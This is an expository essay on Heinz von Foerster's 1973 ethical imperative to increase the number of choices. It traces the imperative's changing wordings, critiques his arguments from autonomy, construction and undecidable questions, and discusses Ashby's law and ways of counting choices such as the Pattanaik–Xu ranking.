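# Heinz von Foerster's imperative to increase the number of choices, and its use as a design rule for AI

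## What von Foerster said, and when

Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002) was an Austrian-American physicist and a founder of second-order cybernetics, which studies systems of control and communication together with their observers. In 1973 he proposed one rule for ethics, "Act always so as to increase the number of choices", and named it the ethical imperative. Family therapists and designers took it up. In 2020 Hannes Hornischer and colleagues interpreted the imperative computationally as Future State Maximization (FSX), in which an agent picks the action that leaves the most future states within its reach. The computer scientist Dodig-Crnkovic, in *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster’s Ethical Imperative*, replied that people still need dialogue to settle which choices are good. Both sides start from the 1973 wording and note that von Foerster later changed it.

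### A physicist in the Macy circle

Von Foerster came to cybernetics through a theory of forgetting. In Vienna after the Second World War, he suspected that memories decay exponentially and tested this against the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's data on nonsense syllables. The curve did not fit at first, because each test had also been a chance to relearn part of the list. When he added a term for relearning, it fitted very well, and he suggested that changes of state in large molecules might cause the decay. Von Foerster (2003) recalls in *Understanding Understanding*, a collection of his essays, that the publisher sent the manuscript to Erwin Schrödinger, who did not believe it but could find no error in the mathematics.

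The theory appeared in 1948. Von Foerster sailed for New York the next year, and within days the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch invited him to present it at a small conference of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". About twenty people attended, including Norbert Wiener, John von Neumann, Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Von Foerster knew about 25 words of English. The group liked his theory but found his delivery abominable, and appointed him editor of the proceedings so that he would learn the language. He immediately proposed a title he could pronounce, "Cybernetics", after the book Wiener had published a few months before. Von Foerster tells this story in an interview printed with *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991).

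He edited five volumes of the conferences while working on electron tubes at the University of Illinois, and then founded the Biological Computer Laboratory there. Riegler (2005), in *Act always so as to increase the number of scientific perspectives*, dates the laboratory to 1958–1974 and says its researchers included the British cyberneticians W. Ross Ashby and Gordon Pask and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana.

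These people shared an interest in circular causation. By von Foerster's definition, cybernetics begins where an effector, such as a motor or a muscle, is connected to a sensory organ whose signals act back on the effector. He gave the example of a girl who enters a dark room and wants light. Nobody could compute the path of her hand in advance, but the outcome is predictable because her eyes repeatedly register how far the hand is from the switch and the hand corrects. A physicist studying the scene asks how the closed switch heats the wire in the lamp, while a cybernetician asks how the wish for a lit room, together with the loop between eye and hand, brings the hand to the switch.

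In second-order cybernetics, the person asking the question also asks it about himself. It takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory has to account for its own writing, and its author has to account for himself. Von Foerster credited Mead with the impulse. In an address that he dated to about 1968, she had spoken about cybernetics in a cybernetic way, and when she could not be reached for a title, he titled it "Cybernetics of Cybernetics". In his shortest formulation, first-order cybernetics is the cybernetics of observed systems and second-order cybernetics is the cybernetics of observing systems.

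In a 1979 paper that borrows Mead's title, von Foerster illustrated the shift with obscenity. If Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a good deal about Mr X and very little about the painting, so judges who try to list the properties of obscene objects will end up describing themselves. The paper's passage on purpose matters more for ethics. An observer can stipulate either the purpose of the system he observes or his own purpose. Von Foerster thought that a cybernetics of society had to be of the second kind, because people who do not set their own purpose will have somebody else set it for them, and will then have the excuse that they only obeyed orders.

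### The wordings in order

The imperative first appears in "On Constructing a Reality", an address von Foerster gave on 17 April 1973 to the Environmental Design Research Association, which met at the College of Architecture of Virginia Polytechnic Institute in Blacksburg. Most of the talk is about perception. He argued that the environment as we perceive it is our own invention, discussing the eye's blind spot, the wiring of the retina and learning in cats. On the last page he asked what follows for ethics and aesthetics, and gave an imperative for each. The ethical imperative is "Act always so as to increase the number of choices", and the aesthetical one is "If you desire to see, learn how to act."

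The second line had an experiment behind it, which von Foerster had described in Nuremberg three weeks earlier. Volunteers watched a screen that showed the projections of a four-dimensional figure, a confusing series of seemingly unrelated shapes. Those who turned the figure themselves, with two hand controls, usually grasped within 20 to 40 minutes that they were seeing a single object. When the instructor worked the controls and explained the geometry as often as anyone asked, the same insight took four to eight hours. The trials were still running and von Foerster gave no number of participants, so the result is suggestive at best, but it illustrates what he meant by saying that one has to act in order to see. No experiment in either talk bears on the ethical line in this way. That line follows a short passage on autonomy and responsibility. His fuller case for it came later and rests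 on undecidable questions. No accepted framework settles these questions, so whoever answers one chooses the answer and is responsible for it.

Von Foerster gave a second wording at the end of his essay "Disorder/Order: Discovery or Invention?", which *Heinz von Foerster*, a collection of quotations, dates to 1984. He said that social theorists usually explain what holds a society together by sets of prohibitions of the form "Thou shalt not". He proposed instead: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." This wording makes "I" the subject and adds the word "total", which he did not explain and which is missing from the later versions. "Total" may mean everybody's choices added together, which would make the maxim much more demanding, but the only basis for that reading is this one word. In the discussion afterwards, the psychologist Paul Watzlawick asked whether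 someone who sees that he constructs his own reality is thereby also free, and von Foerster agreed without reservation.

Von Foerster then gave an address in Paris, which sources date either to 1990, when he delivered it, or to 1991, when it was published. Pangaro, in *Invitation to Recursioning*, lists it as the opening address of a conference on systems and family therapy on 4 October 1990, and a catalogue entry, ISSS's *Ethics and Second-order Cybernetics (von Foerster)*, gives the same day. A French translation appeared in a 1991 book, and the English text has been dated 1991 ever since.

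The organisers had given von Foerster the topic of ethics, and he opened by declaring that one cannot talk about it. He took the thought from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which says that ethics cannot be put into words. To get round this, he told an allegory in which Ethics has two sisters, Metaphysics and Dialogics, who let her stay out of sight. Metaphysics asks what she should take back to the metaphysicians, his term for anyone who decides an undecidable question. Ethics replies that they "should always try to act so as to increase the number of choices." The earlier versions did not include "try", which allows for the possibility that a person aims at more choices and fails.

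In the interview that followed, the therapist Yveline Rey reminded him of his two imperatives from 1973 and asked how they related to change. He invented a third, therapeutic one on the spot: "If you want to be yourself, change!" He evidently enjoyed the form, and it would be a mistake to read any of these sentences as carefully drafted rules.

For the American Society for Cybernetics meeting in Chicago in May 1995, he compiled a six-page booklet of his maxims, *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (von Foerster, 1995). The booklet returns to the original form of the imperative, "Act always". The online edition adds that "I always act so as to increase the number of choices" is a preferred form. It is unclear whether von Foerster or his transcriber added this remark.

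Von Foerster explicitly corrected the imperative in his conversations with the interviewer Bernhard Pörksen, published in German in 1998 and in English in 2002. In the English edition, as quoted by Dodig-Crnkovic, he said that he had not chosen his words very carefully in the first version and would have done better to write, "Heinz, act always as to increase the number of choices." In a note to the online anthology, a reader named Horst Lehrheuer instead gives the revised form as "I always try to act so as to increase the number of choices." He attributes it to a conversation with Pörksen but is not certain of the book. In both versions von Foerster addresses the imperative to himself, which was the point that mattered to him.

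### From a command to a resolution

He minded because of a distinction he had drawn in Paris between two positions a person can take. Someone who thinks of himself as an independent observer, watching the world go by, can tell other people how to think and act. He says "Thou shalt" and "Thou shalt not", which von Foerster saw as the origin of moral codes. Someone who thinks of himself as a participant, whose every act changes both himself and the world, can only tell himself what to do. He says "I shall" and "I shall not", which von Foerster saw as the origin of ethics. By that standard, the 1973 sentence belongs to morals despite being labelled "ethical", because "Act always" tells other people what to do.

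When the same content is put in the first person, it binds only the speaker and anyone else who adopts it. It gives the speaker no grounds to accuse a neighbour of failing to increase the number of choices. Nobody else enforces it, either. Here von Foerster again drew on Wittgenstein, who remarked that the first thought on hearing "Thou shalt" is to ask what happens if one does not. If ethical reward and punishment exist, they must lie in the action itself. A resolution fits this view because a person who breaks his own resolution answers only to himself.

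Von Foerster explained his dislike of commands in a 1998 interview with Pörksen, *Die Naturgesetze können von uns geschrieben werden*. He said that the mere word "law" made him see a prison and want to run, and he held that any law permits only one view of things and one correct way of behaving. On this view, a law commanding people to increase choices would remove their choice whether to follow it. He was thinking of National Socialism, when, as he put it, laws had legalised murder and the right question was who had invented them. Pörksen objected that this reasoning would undermine every law against a crime, since crimes do occur and the law could always be blamed for not fitting human behaviour. Von Foerster granted the objection and made a narrower claim, that people invent laws and are responsible for the laws they invent. Only the narrower claim is defensible. It implies that people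 are responsible for the commands they issue, but it does not show that commands are always worse than resolutions.

Von Foerster was also less consistent than the correction suggests. He had a first-person version by 1984. Yet in Paris, minutes after distinguishing "Thou shalt" from "I shall", he had a personified Ethics send word to the metaphysicians of what they "should" do, which is advice to other people. Five years later he printed the command again. Even "Heinz, act always" is still an order, though addressed only to himself. He probably took the distinction seriously but didn't always phrase the principle to match. He surely knew that a resolution spoken from a podium works as a recommendation anyway.

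The change to "I shall" specifies who must act, but not whose choices should increase. A person could follow every version, except perhaps the one from 1984, by increasing only his own choices. Other remarks by von Foerster point away from this reading. Pangaro treats the imperative and a 1972 dictum, "A is better off when B is better off", as belonging together, although the imperative itself contains no such clause.

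### Choices, not options

Paul Pangaro, who designs software and teaches designers, knew von Foerster and often dined at his house. He complains that people misquote the imperative, either as a call to "increase choice", which he finds vague, or as a call to increase "the number of options". Pangaro says that von Foerster disliked the word "options" because it suggests a large number of arbitrary variations, and that he wanted a thoughtful set of viable alternatives, each a path to effective action given one's goals.

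For example, if thirty-eight of the forty dishes on a restaurant menu contain nuts, a guest with a severe nut allergy has forty options but only two choices. Adding ten more dishes with nuts would increase the guest's options but not their choices.

This is one person's report of a private conversation. Pangaro dates the conversation to 1998 and published his account more than a decade later. None of the wordings above includes "viable" or mentions goals, and all of them refer to a number. The report is plausible, but it calls for some caution because it makes the maxim more sensible, and an admirer is likely to remember the sensible version. A drawback of counting only viable alternatives is that somebody has to judge viability, which depends on what the person choosing is trying to do.

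Von Foerster was strict about measurement. Pangaro remembers him correcting the saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. Von Foerster said that only the measure of the whole can be greater than the sum of the measures of the parts, and that people are responsible for the measures they choose. Pangaro also remembers him being annoyed at a university systems programme for not teaching its students what a bit of information is.

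### State, action, policy and bit

Four terms are enough to understand how others have tried to quantify choices, and the example of the girl at the light switch can illustrate them.

A *state* describes everything in a situation that affects what can happen next. "The room is dark, the girl stands at the door, the lamp has power" is a state. The colour of her shoes belongs in it only if it affects what she can do.

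An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as turning the switch, walking on in the dark or calling for help. Actions lead from one state to another, either reliably or only with some probability. If the bulb is old, for example, turning the switch brings light nine times in ten.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state the agent may be in. "If the room is dark, turn the switch; if it is light, leave the switch alone" is a policy. A policy may also leave something to chance, as when the girl usually turns the switch but sometimes walks on in the dark. The policy describes how she behaves, which can differ widely from the list of actions open to her.

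A *bit* is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a lamp is on or off. Suppose the room has three lamps, each with its own switch. The girl can then produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements of light, and finding out which one she picked takes three yes-or-no questions, one for each lamp. Eight equally available choices are therefore three bits. In general, *N* equally available choices are log₂ *N* bits, the power to which one must raise 2 to get *N*. Doubling the number of choices always adds one bit, whether from two to four or from a thousand to two thousand, but adding a ninth choice to eight adds only about 0.17 of a bit.

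The words "equally available" matter here. If the bulb in the third lamp is dead, the girl can still set the three switches in eight ways, but the room can look only four different ways. Someone who judges by the light will count two bits.

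## His argument from responsibility to choice

A designer can count choices in bits, but the count gives no reason to want more of them. Von Foerster gave his reasons in two main talks, at Blacksburg in 1973 and in Paris in 1990, and in a transitional one in 1984. His arguments are hard to state exactly. Kaspar (2012), in *Kybernetische Ethik*, a Vienna thesis on his ethics, notes that he hardly refers to sources, so she had to draw most of the connections herself. Sweeting, in *Undeciding the Decidable*, finds that the main arguments of the Paris address rely on skilful rhetoric, which makes them difficult to contest precisely. Setting out his arguments as numbered premises therefore takes some interpretation, above all at the last step of each.

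### The man in the bowler hat

Von Foerster's 1973 argument starts from physiology. He pictured the nervous system as two closed loops. In the first, the muscles move the body, the movement changes what the senses register, and the senses change what the muscles do next. In the second, nervous activity makes the pituitary gland release hormones, which alter how the junctions between nerve cells work. The system therefore acts on both its own signals and how it processes them. In his Nuremberg lecture he had estimated that about 2 × 10⁸ sensory points face the outside world and 2 × 10¹³ face the inside, which would make the system 100,000 times more sensitive to internal changes than to external ones.

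1. A nervous system organises itself so that it computes a stable reality.
2. An organism with such a system regulates its own regulation, and so it is autonomous.
3. If I alone decide how I act, I am responsible for my action.
4. This looks like solipsism, the view that I am the only reality and the world exists in my imagination.
5. But the solipsist's imagined world contains beings like himself, and each of them could make the same claim.
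6. The principle of relativity rejects any claim that holds for each of two parties separately but not for both together.
7. So neither party is the centre of the universe. The relation between them is, and "reality = community".
8. Therefore, act always so as to increase the number of choices.

The argument has a problem between its second and third steps, because "autonomy" changes its meaning. Von Foerster stipulated autonomy, in the sense of self-regulation, for every living organism. Snails are autonomous in this sense, but nobody holds them responsible for what they do. In Nuremberg he argued that because the causes of his actions lay within him, he was his own regulator. But the causes of an epileptic seizure also lie within the person, who has not decided to have it. The third premise may well be true of people who deliberate, but the two loops do not show that anyone deliberates.

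Von Foerster illustrated the solipsist with a drawing of a gentleman in a bowler hat, whose head contains other people who may be imagining him in turn. He had used the same gentleman in Chicago in 1959, when he argued that a self-organising system needs energy and order from an environment. He first had to establish that an environment exists, so he offered the gentleman as a reductio ad absurdum of the view that it does not. He compared this with a quarrel between astronomers in which people on Earth may hold that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and people on Venus may hold the same of Venus, but neither group can maintain its claim once the two meet.

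This argument fails as a proof, because the solipsist can reply that a character in his dream who claims to be the dreamer is wrong. If two people each claim to hold the only winning ticket, they cannot both be right, but one of them may be. By 1973 von Foerster no longer claimed a proof, perhaps because he had seen this weakness. He said that the principle of relativity is not a logical necessity, that nobody can prove it true or false, and that he was free to adopt it or reject it. If he rejected it, he would be the centre of the universe and his language would be monologue. The argument therefore depends on a decision, and seventeen years later he made such decisions the centre of his ethics.

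Even if one decides as he did, the last step is missing, because he moved from "reality = community" to his two imperatives without giving a reason. A person may believe firmly that other people are real and still treat them badly. Von Foerster needs a premise about value, perhaps that if I care about being able to choose, and have given up my claim to a special position, then I must also care about your being able to choose. The usual wordings of the imperative leave open whether to count other people's choices alongside one's own. This premise, which is in the spirit of the principle of relativity, gives a reason to do so. But it gives no reason to increase anyone's choices, since two people with few choices each satisfy it as well as two people with many.

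### Are we responsible for what we construct?

In *Disorder/Order*, von Foerster (1984) argues from a puzzle instead of from physiology. He wrote down the digits 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 and challenged the mathematicians in the room to find a rule for them that did more than repeat the list. He later explained that the digits are in alphabetical order when spelt out in English. How much order we find in an arrangement therefore depends on the language we use to describe it. He concluded that, since we choose our language, we invent order and disorder, and that whoever invents something is responsible for it. He named autonomy, responsibility and choice as the three columns of his position and ended with the imperative.

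The example does not support so strong a conclusion. Once somebody has settled on English, the digits are in alphabetical order whether he likes it or not. The mathematics of description also shows that an arrangement's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, however long the arrangement is, so the choice of language hardly matters for very long arrangements. In the discussion, the brain researcher Karl Pribram asked why, if we invent order, things happen in his laboratory that surprise him. Von Foerster answered that Pribram was so inventive that he invented even his surprises. But if people also invent whatever contradicts them, then being responsible for one's inventions means being responsible for everything, and the word no longer distinguishes what a person decided from what happened to him.

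Constructivists, who hold that knowers build their picture of the world rather than copy it, disagree about this step. Open University teaching material on systems practice accepts it because a person must choose an epistemological position and cannot take one as given, so the choice involves taking responsibility. *Constructivists Should Drop the Claim of Ethical Responsibility*, a commentary on an article by Andreas Quale, rejects it. The commentary agrees with Quale that constructivism is ethically neutral, but adds that radical constructivists do not present it as neutral and that their use of "personal responsibility" is ambivalent.

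The critic seems to be right, because "I am responsible for my view of the world" is ambivalent. It can mean that the view originates with me, or that I have to answer for it to somebody. Constructivism supports at most the first claim. Much of the construction is also involuntary. For example, the brain fills in the eye's blind spot automatically, and nobody could sensibly blame a person for that. In *The Certainty of Uncertainty*, a book of his interviews with the founders of constructivism, Poerksen (2004; spelled Pörksen above) insists that they do not deny an external world. They deny only that anyone can know it independently of a knower. People can therefore still be mistaken, and others can call them to account, but this position does not by itself oblige anyone to listen.

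Constructivism can also be used to avoid responsibility. Sweeting points out that someone who says "those may be your facts, but these are mine" seems to take full responsibility while withdrawing from the people who could hold him to it. A judge who believes in plain facts, meanwhile, can still take responsibility for her verdict. Von Foerster may not have needed constructivism as much as he thought. He conceded to Pörksen in 1998 that he was probably no anti-realist. He objected to hiding behind the supposed reality of a law. He argued that nobody should say "I say it because it is so", and that the formula that makes responsibility visible is "It is as you say it is."

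### Questions that nobody can settle for us

In Paris, von Foerster based the argument on a distinction between decidable and undecidable questions. He began by asking whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2. Anyone can answer in two seconds, and it would take no longer if the number had seven million digits. Other questions are so hard that they have stayed open for centuries. He thought all of these are decidable, because the framework in which we ask them and the rules for getting from question to answer already determine the answer. The question of how the universe began is undecidable in principle. Nobody was there to watch, and people give very different answers. From this distinction he derived what he called his metaphysical postulate: "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide."

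1. The framework of a decidable question settles its answer, so we have nothing to decide.
2. Some questions are undecidable in principle.
3. Nothing compels us to answer an undecidable question one way or the other, not even logic, so we are free.
4. Whoever is free to choose is responsible for the choice.
5. People evade this responsibility by appealing to hierarchy, to necessity or to objectivity.
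6. Therefore, one should try to act so as to increase the number of choices.

The best part of the address is his account of how people evade responsibility. In a hierarchy, everyone can say that he was told to do X, and nobody can find the person responsible. Politicians say "I have no choice but X" when they could say that they chose X from many options. Observers who claim objectivity leave themselves out of their descriptions and so become copying machines. He traced all three evasions to the choice between the observer's position and the participant's, and said that people who had taken either position did not realise they had made a decision.

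Glanville (2024), in *Understanding Systems*, a review of von Foerster's conversations with Pörksen that he completed soon after von Foerster's death, treats this as the central point. We cannot know whether there is a reality independent of our minds, but we must choose whether to act as if there is. Sweeting reports that elsewhere Glanville preferred a third answer, which was to remain undecided and oppose anyone who tried to settle the question for other people, so that both answers stayed available. Of the responses to the Paris address, this one perhaps comes closest to following the imperative.

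### Two kinds of undecidability

The mathematics in the address supports the distinction less well than it seems to. Von Foerster's two examples of hard but decidable questions were Fermat's last theorem and Goldbach's conjecture, both still open in 1990. Fermat claimed that no cube is the sum of two cubes, and likewise for all higher powers. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 12 is 5 + 7. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, which confirmed that it was decidable. Nobody has yet proved Goldbach's conjecture or found a counterexample, so von Foerster's classification of it remains unconfirmed.

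Von Foerster justified the search for a Goldbach proof by saying that the logical framework guarantees a path from any point in it to any other. He then cited Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 that there is no such guarantee. In any consistent system of rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. So the first premise is false as it stands, because a mathematical framework does not necessarily settle every question that can be asked within it.

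Gödel's kind of undecidability also does not leave us free in the way von Foerster wanted. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the usual rules of arithmetic could neither prove nor refute it, it would have to be true. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and anyone could refute the conjecture by checking all pairs of smaller primes against that number. A mathematician could still add an axiom that denied the conjecture, but the even numbers we count with would still be sums of two primes, so it would be odd to speak of a responsible decision here.

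If the origin of the universe is undecidable, it is undecidable in some other sense. Von Foerster's first reason, that nobody was there to watch, is a bad one, because nobody watched the dinosaurs die out either, and we investigate that from what they left behind. He mentioned in the same passage that large radio antennas pick up remnants of the Big Bang. When Albert Müller and Karl Müller later suggested to him that astrophysicists could make the question decidable, he gave a better reason, which Sweeting quotes at length. He compared astrophysics to chess. Once we have agreed to play, the rules of telescopes and spectra lead to certain conclusions, but the choice of which game to play remains undecidable. Sweeting accordingly separates undecidability from lack of evidence. A question can be decidable although nobody yet knows the answer, and new evidence would not make the question of origins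 decidable if people differ over what they are asking.

This second account is the one worth keeping, and it fits the definition of an undecidable question as one that no accepted framework settles. The difficulty is that people choose between games for a purpose, and the purpose often determines which one they choose. Someone who wants to know the age of the universe has good reason to prefer spectroscopy to a creation story, while someone who wants to know what his life is for may not. Von Foerster joked that he was most inclined to trust Chuang Tse's account because Chuang Tse was the oldest witness and so the closest to the event, which is funny because age is plainly the wrong criterion for the purpose.

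### What follows from being free

Even for a question that is undecidable in the better sense, "nothing compels us" means less than von Foerster thought. It means only that no chain of reasoning forces the answer, and upbringing, fear or habit may still cause it. In the 1998 interview he described his favourite model, contrasting a trivial machine, which always gives the same output for the same input, with a non-trivial one, which has a hidden inner state. His example answers the letter A with 1 in one state and with 4 in another, and it changes state as it runs. An observer who does not know the rules cannot work them out by experiment, because even with an alphabet of four letters there are too many possible machines to search. Yet the machine follows its rules exactly and could not have done otherwise. Von Foerster held that people are non-trivial machines, but this would show only that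 they are unpredictable, not that they are free.

Pörksen asked how people can be unpredictable in principle if they keep appointments. Von Foerster replied that if someone enters any positive number into a pocket calculator and keeps pressing the square-root key, the display settles at 1. In the same way, he said, people who keep reacting to one another settle into stable habits, such as a shared language. This explains predictable behaviour, but it doesn't make the argument for responsibility any easier, because nobody in particular decided on the habits.

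The first premise also excuses people whom von Foerster meant to hold responsible. When an official says he was told to do X, the question of what his orders require may be decidable, with a clear answer in the rulebook. By the metaphysical postulate he then has nothing to decide, and so, it seems, nothing to answer for. Von Foerster can reply only that the official decided to treat the rulebook as binding, and that whether to do so was an undecidable question. That is surely what he meant, and it matches his view that every law has an author. But this reply makes the official responsible for adopting the framework rather than for following the order, and most officials never chose their framework on any particular day.

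Sweeting proposes a more useful division. Someone who answers a decidable question is responsible for getting it right, but not for what the right answer is. An engineer who miscalculates the load on a bridge, for example, could not excuse the error by saying that arithmetic had already settled the answer. A professional who works under a code of practice has to comply with it but did not write it. Members of a committee that revises the code have to decide whom it should protect and which values come first, and they are responsible for what they write and for its consequences. The professional can also refuse by leaving the profession, and a committee member can refuse by resigning. On this account, the kind of responsibility varies from case to case, but some always remains.

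### From one alternative to many

In Paris, von Foerster told a story instead of giving a reason why free and responsible people should increase the number of choices. A friend who had grown up in Marrakesh, on the street between the Jewish and the Arabic quarters, told him that both sides were right and that the problem was not truth but trust. Von Foerster then went straight to the allegory of the sisters, in which Ethics advises increasing the number of choices but does not defend the advice.

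The most plausible missing premise is the familiar principle that nobody is responsible for an act to which there was no alternative. It lies in his contrast between "I have no choice but X" and "Among the many choices I had, I decided on X". If we want people to be responsible, we should therefore leave them alternatives. This is sensible, but it requires only that they have at least one reasonable alternative. A clerk with only one form to sign can say that he had no choice. He loses that excuse once there is a second form he could reasonably sign instead, and adding more forms makes no further difference. The argument supports a rule such as "never leave anyone with only one choice", but not a rule to always increase the number of choices.

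One could argue that responsibility comes in degrees, and that the more good alternatives a person has, the more the outcome depends on him rather than on his circumstances. That seems true over some range. A graduate with ten job offers has less reason to blame fate for her career than one with two. But this holds as long as the alternatives differ in ways she cares about, and von Foerster's imperative refers only to their number. The argument also assumes that more responsibility is better. Von Foerster observed that freedom of choice is a gift from heaven for some people, while for others the responsibility that comes with it is an unbearable burden, but he did not say why the second group should have more responsibility.

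He could hardly have closed this gap completely without contradicting himself. If a compelling argument established the imperative, "Should I increase the number of choices?" would be a decidable question, and by his own postulate accepting the imperative would not be the free decision he wanted it to be. The two talks are best read as an invitation to adopt an attitude, with reasons that make it attractive. That is respectable enough in ethics, but a designer cannot expect the argument to persuade a client who prefers safety or equality to choice.

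In the second half of the Paris address, von Foerster said Descartes should have concluded "I think, therefore we are", since he published his thought for other people to read. He said the function of language is to reach out to the other person, and that this is the root of conscience. Like the principle of relativity in 1973, this argument brings in the people whose choices are at stake, but it doesn't concern the number of choices or favor a larger one. Dodig-Crnkovic appeals to this dialogue against a purely computational reading.

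### Ashby's law as a second justification

The law of requisite variety, from cybernetics, gives a more technical reason for wanting choices. W. Ross Ashby published it in 1956, some years before he joined von Foerster's laboratory, and summarized it as only variety can destroy variety. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or responses a system has. If *D* different disturbances can occur, a regulator has *R* different responses, and different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response, then at least *D*/*R* different outcomes remain, whatever the regulator does. Measured in bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses.

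In a shower, for example, the water might arrive 0 to 5 degrees too hot, in whole degrees, which makes six possible disturbances. The valve can either leave the water alone or cool it by 3 degrees. With the best use of the valve, the water ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too hot. Six disturbances divided by two responses gives these three outcomes, or in bits, about 2.58 − 1 = 1.58. A valve with three settings, which cool by 0, 2 or 4 degrees, reduces the outcomes to two. With six settings, from 0 to 5 degrees, the water is always at the right temperature.

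Von Foerster did not appeal to Ashby's law in Blacksburg, in the 1984 lecture or in Paris, although he knew Ashby well and almost certainly knew the law. There are good reasons not to make that appeal for him, even if his imperative can look like the ethical form of the law because more responses can mean better control.

The law gives the number of responses needed only for a specified purpose. If the bather is content with water up to 2 degrees too hot, two settings are enough and she has no use for the other four. Enough variety is necessary for control but does not guarantee it, because the settings also have to be the right ones. If she wants exact control, a valve offering 0, 3, 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees of cooling would have the six settings she needs, but it would hold the temperature no better than the valve with two.

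A further difficulty arises when a regulator controls a person. A regulator succeeds by keeping the variety of outcomes small. A prison warder who wants quiet corridors, for example, can deal with the disturbance from prisoners' behaviour by acquiring more responses, or by locking the cell doors so that the prisoners have fewer things to do. Ashby's law provides no grounds for preferring either. It therefore gives regulators the same reason to want more choices for themselves and to take choices from whoever disturbs them, and the latter is close to the opposite of what von Foerster had in mind.

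### Undeciding the decidable

Sweeting, who teaches at the University of Brighton, also objects to the imperative on political grounds. He values it as a defence against moralising and paternalism, but he thinks it belongs to the optimistic liberal individualism of the late twentieth century and gives little help with conflict, inequality or collective action. He argues that on a finite and unequal earth, one has to ask whose possibilities increase and whose do not, what resources that takes, and how each new possibility affects other people.

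The Paris address supports his point. Von Foerster illustrates disagreement with the story of a child in Marrakesh who played with the children of both quarters. When someone asked how people who think they discover the world could live with people who think they invent it, he expected no problem and recommended a family therapist if difficulties developed. This is good advice for people who already trust each other, but it doesn't settle which of two groups should have the land they both want. A resolution that each person makes for himself also cannot by itself coordinate a million people who would all be better off if everyone gave something up.

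Sweeting's remedy is to turn from undecidable questions to decidable ones. He argues that many injustices persist because people take the framework around a question for granted, so the answer looks inevitable. He calls treating such a framework as open again "undeciding". In his simplest example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees only if we assume Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which other geometries do without. Someone who learns this and returns to Euclid gets the same answer as before, but has now chosen the framework. A less abstract example comes from Montreal, where the police had no right to strike. During a long dispute over pensions, they came to work in brightly coloured trousers, which made the decidable question of what to wear on duty undecidable.

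On this basis, Sweeting rereads the imperative. "Choices" can mean options or acts of choosing. The usual reading takes the first sense and asks for more options in each decision. Sweeting takes the second, so that increasing the number of choices means increasing the number of decisions people make. He does not claim that von Foerster intended this, and Pangaro's report that von Foerster wanted a set of viable alternatives suggests that von Foerster did not. But the rereading fixes part of the argument. If we become responsible by deciding, then making more decisions directly brings more responsibility, and there is no need to show that a third option adds anything to a second.

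It does less to resolve the political problems. By wearing coloured trousers, the police officers put pensions back on the agenda, but this did not establish who was right about them, and the city could equally have reopened the officers' terms of employment. People with power can undecide a rule as easily as the weak can, including a rule that protects the weak. No one can question every framework before acting, either. Sweeting admits this tension and says that he does not want to excuse delay. He notes that one may decide to leave a framework alone for the present, and that this decision is itself undecidable.

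## Defining and counting choices

The usual reading of the imperative, which Sweeting sets aside, is that a designer must increase the number of alternatives open to somebody. The designer then has to decide what counts as one alternative. There are at least four quantities to choose from: the number of alternatives, the entropy of the alternatives people take, empowerment, and goal-attainment power. If a visitor in a lift has four buttons, each leading to a different room, and she uses them equally often, all four quantities equal four choices, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits. They differ once two buttons lead to the same room or a button sometimes fails.

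### The number of alternatives

Plain counting has a theorem behind it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer, and proposed three conditions:

1. All menus with a single alternative offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves anything to choose.
2. A menu of two alternatives offers more freedom than a menu with only one of the two.
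3. Adding the same new alternative to two menus, or removing it from both, does not change how they rank.

Only one ranking meets all three conditions. Under it, menu *A* offers at least as much freedom as menu *B* if and only if *A* has at least as many alternatives as *B*, which Ryan (2012) writes as #*A* ≥ #*B* in *Freedom of Opportunity*.

A commuter's menus show why. Under these conditions, the menus {bus, train} and {walk, cycle} offer equal freedom. By the first condition, the bus alone is equal to walking alone, and adding the train to both keeps them equal, so {bus, train} is equal to {walk, train}. The train alone is also equal to cycling alone, and adding walking to both makes {walk, train} equal to {walk, cycle}. So {bus, train} is equal to {walk, cycle}, and the same steps work for any two pairs. By the second condition, {walk, cycle} offers more freedom than {walk}. Adding the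 bus to both shows that a menu of three offers more freedom than a menu of two. The same reasoning extends to menus of any size, regardless of which options they contain.

Pattanaik and Xu called the counting principle naive. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist Foster (2010) weakened their conditions one at a time to find out which one leads to counting. If adding a second alternative must not make a menu worse but need not make it better, the only new ranking allowed is one that treats all menus as equal. If the third condition is also limited to adding alternatives, not removing them, rankings that count alternatives up to some limit and ignore the rest are allowed too. The first condition, which treats all alternatives as interchangeable, forces a count of some kind. Von Foerster's argument from responsibility requires only a second reasonable alternative, so it supports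 a count capped at two.

The usual objection to counting is that it gives near-duplicates the same weight as distinct alternatives. A commuter who can take the train or a blue car has two alternatives, as does one who can take a blue car or a red car that is otherwise identical. Most people would say that the first commuter has more choice. The third condition causes this problem, because adding the red car to a menu with only the train provides a new way of travelling, while adding it to a menu with only the blue car provides just a new colour.

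Amartya Sen, the economist who did most to start this literature, objected that counting alternatives ignores their quality. Under a simple count, three bad alternatives give a person as much freedom as three good ones, which seems wrong if freedom is something people have reason to value.

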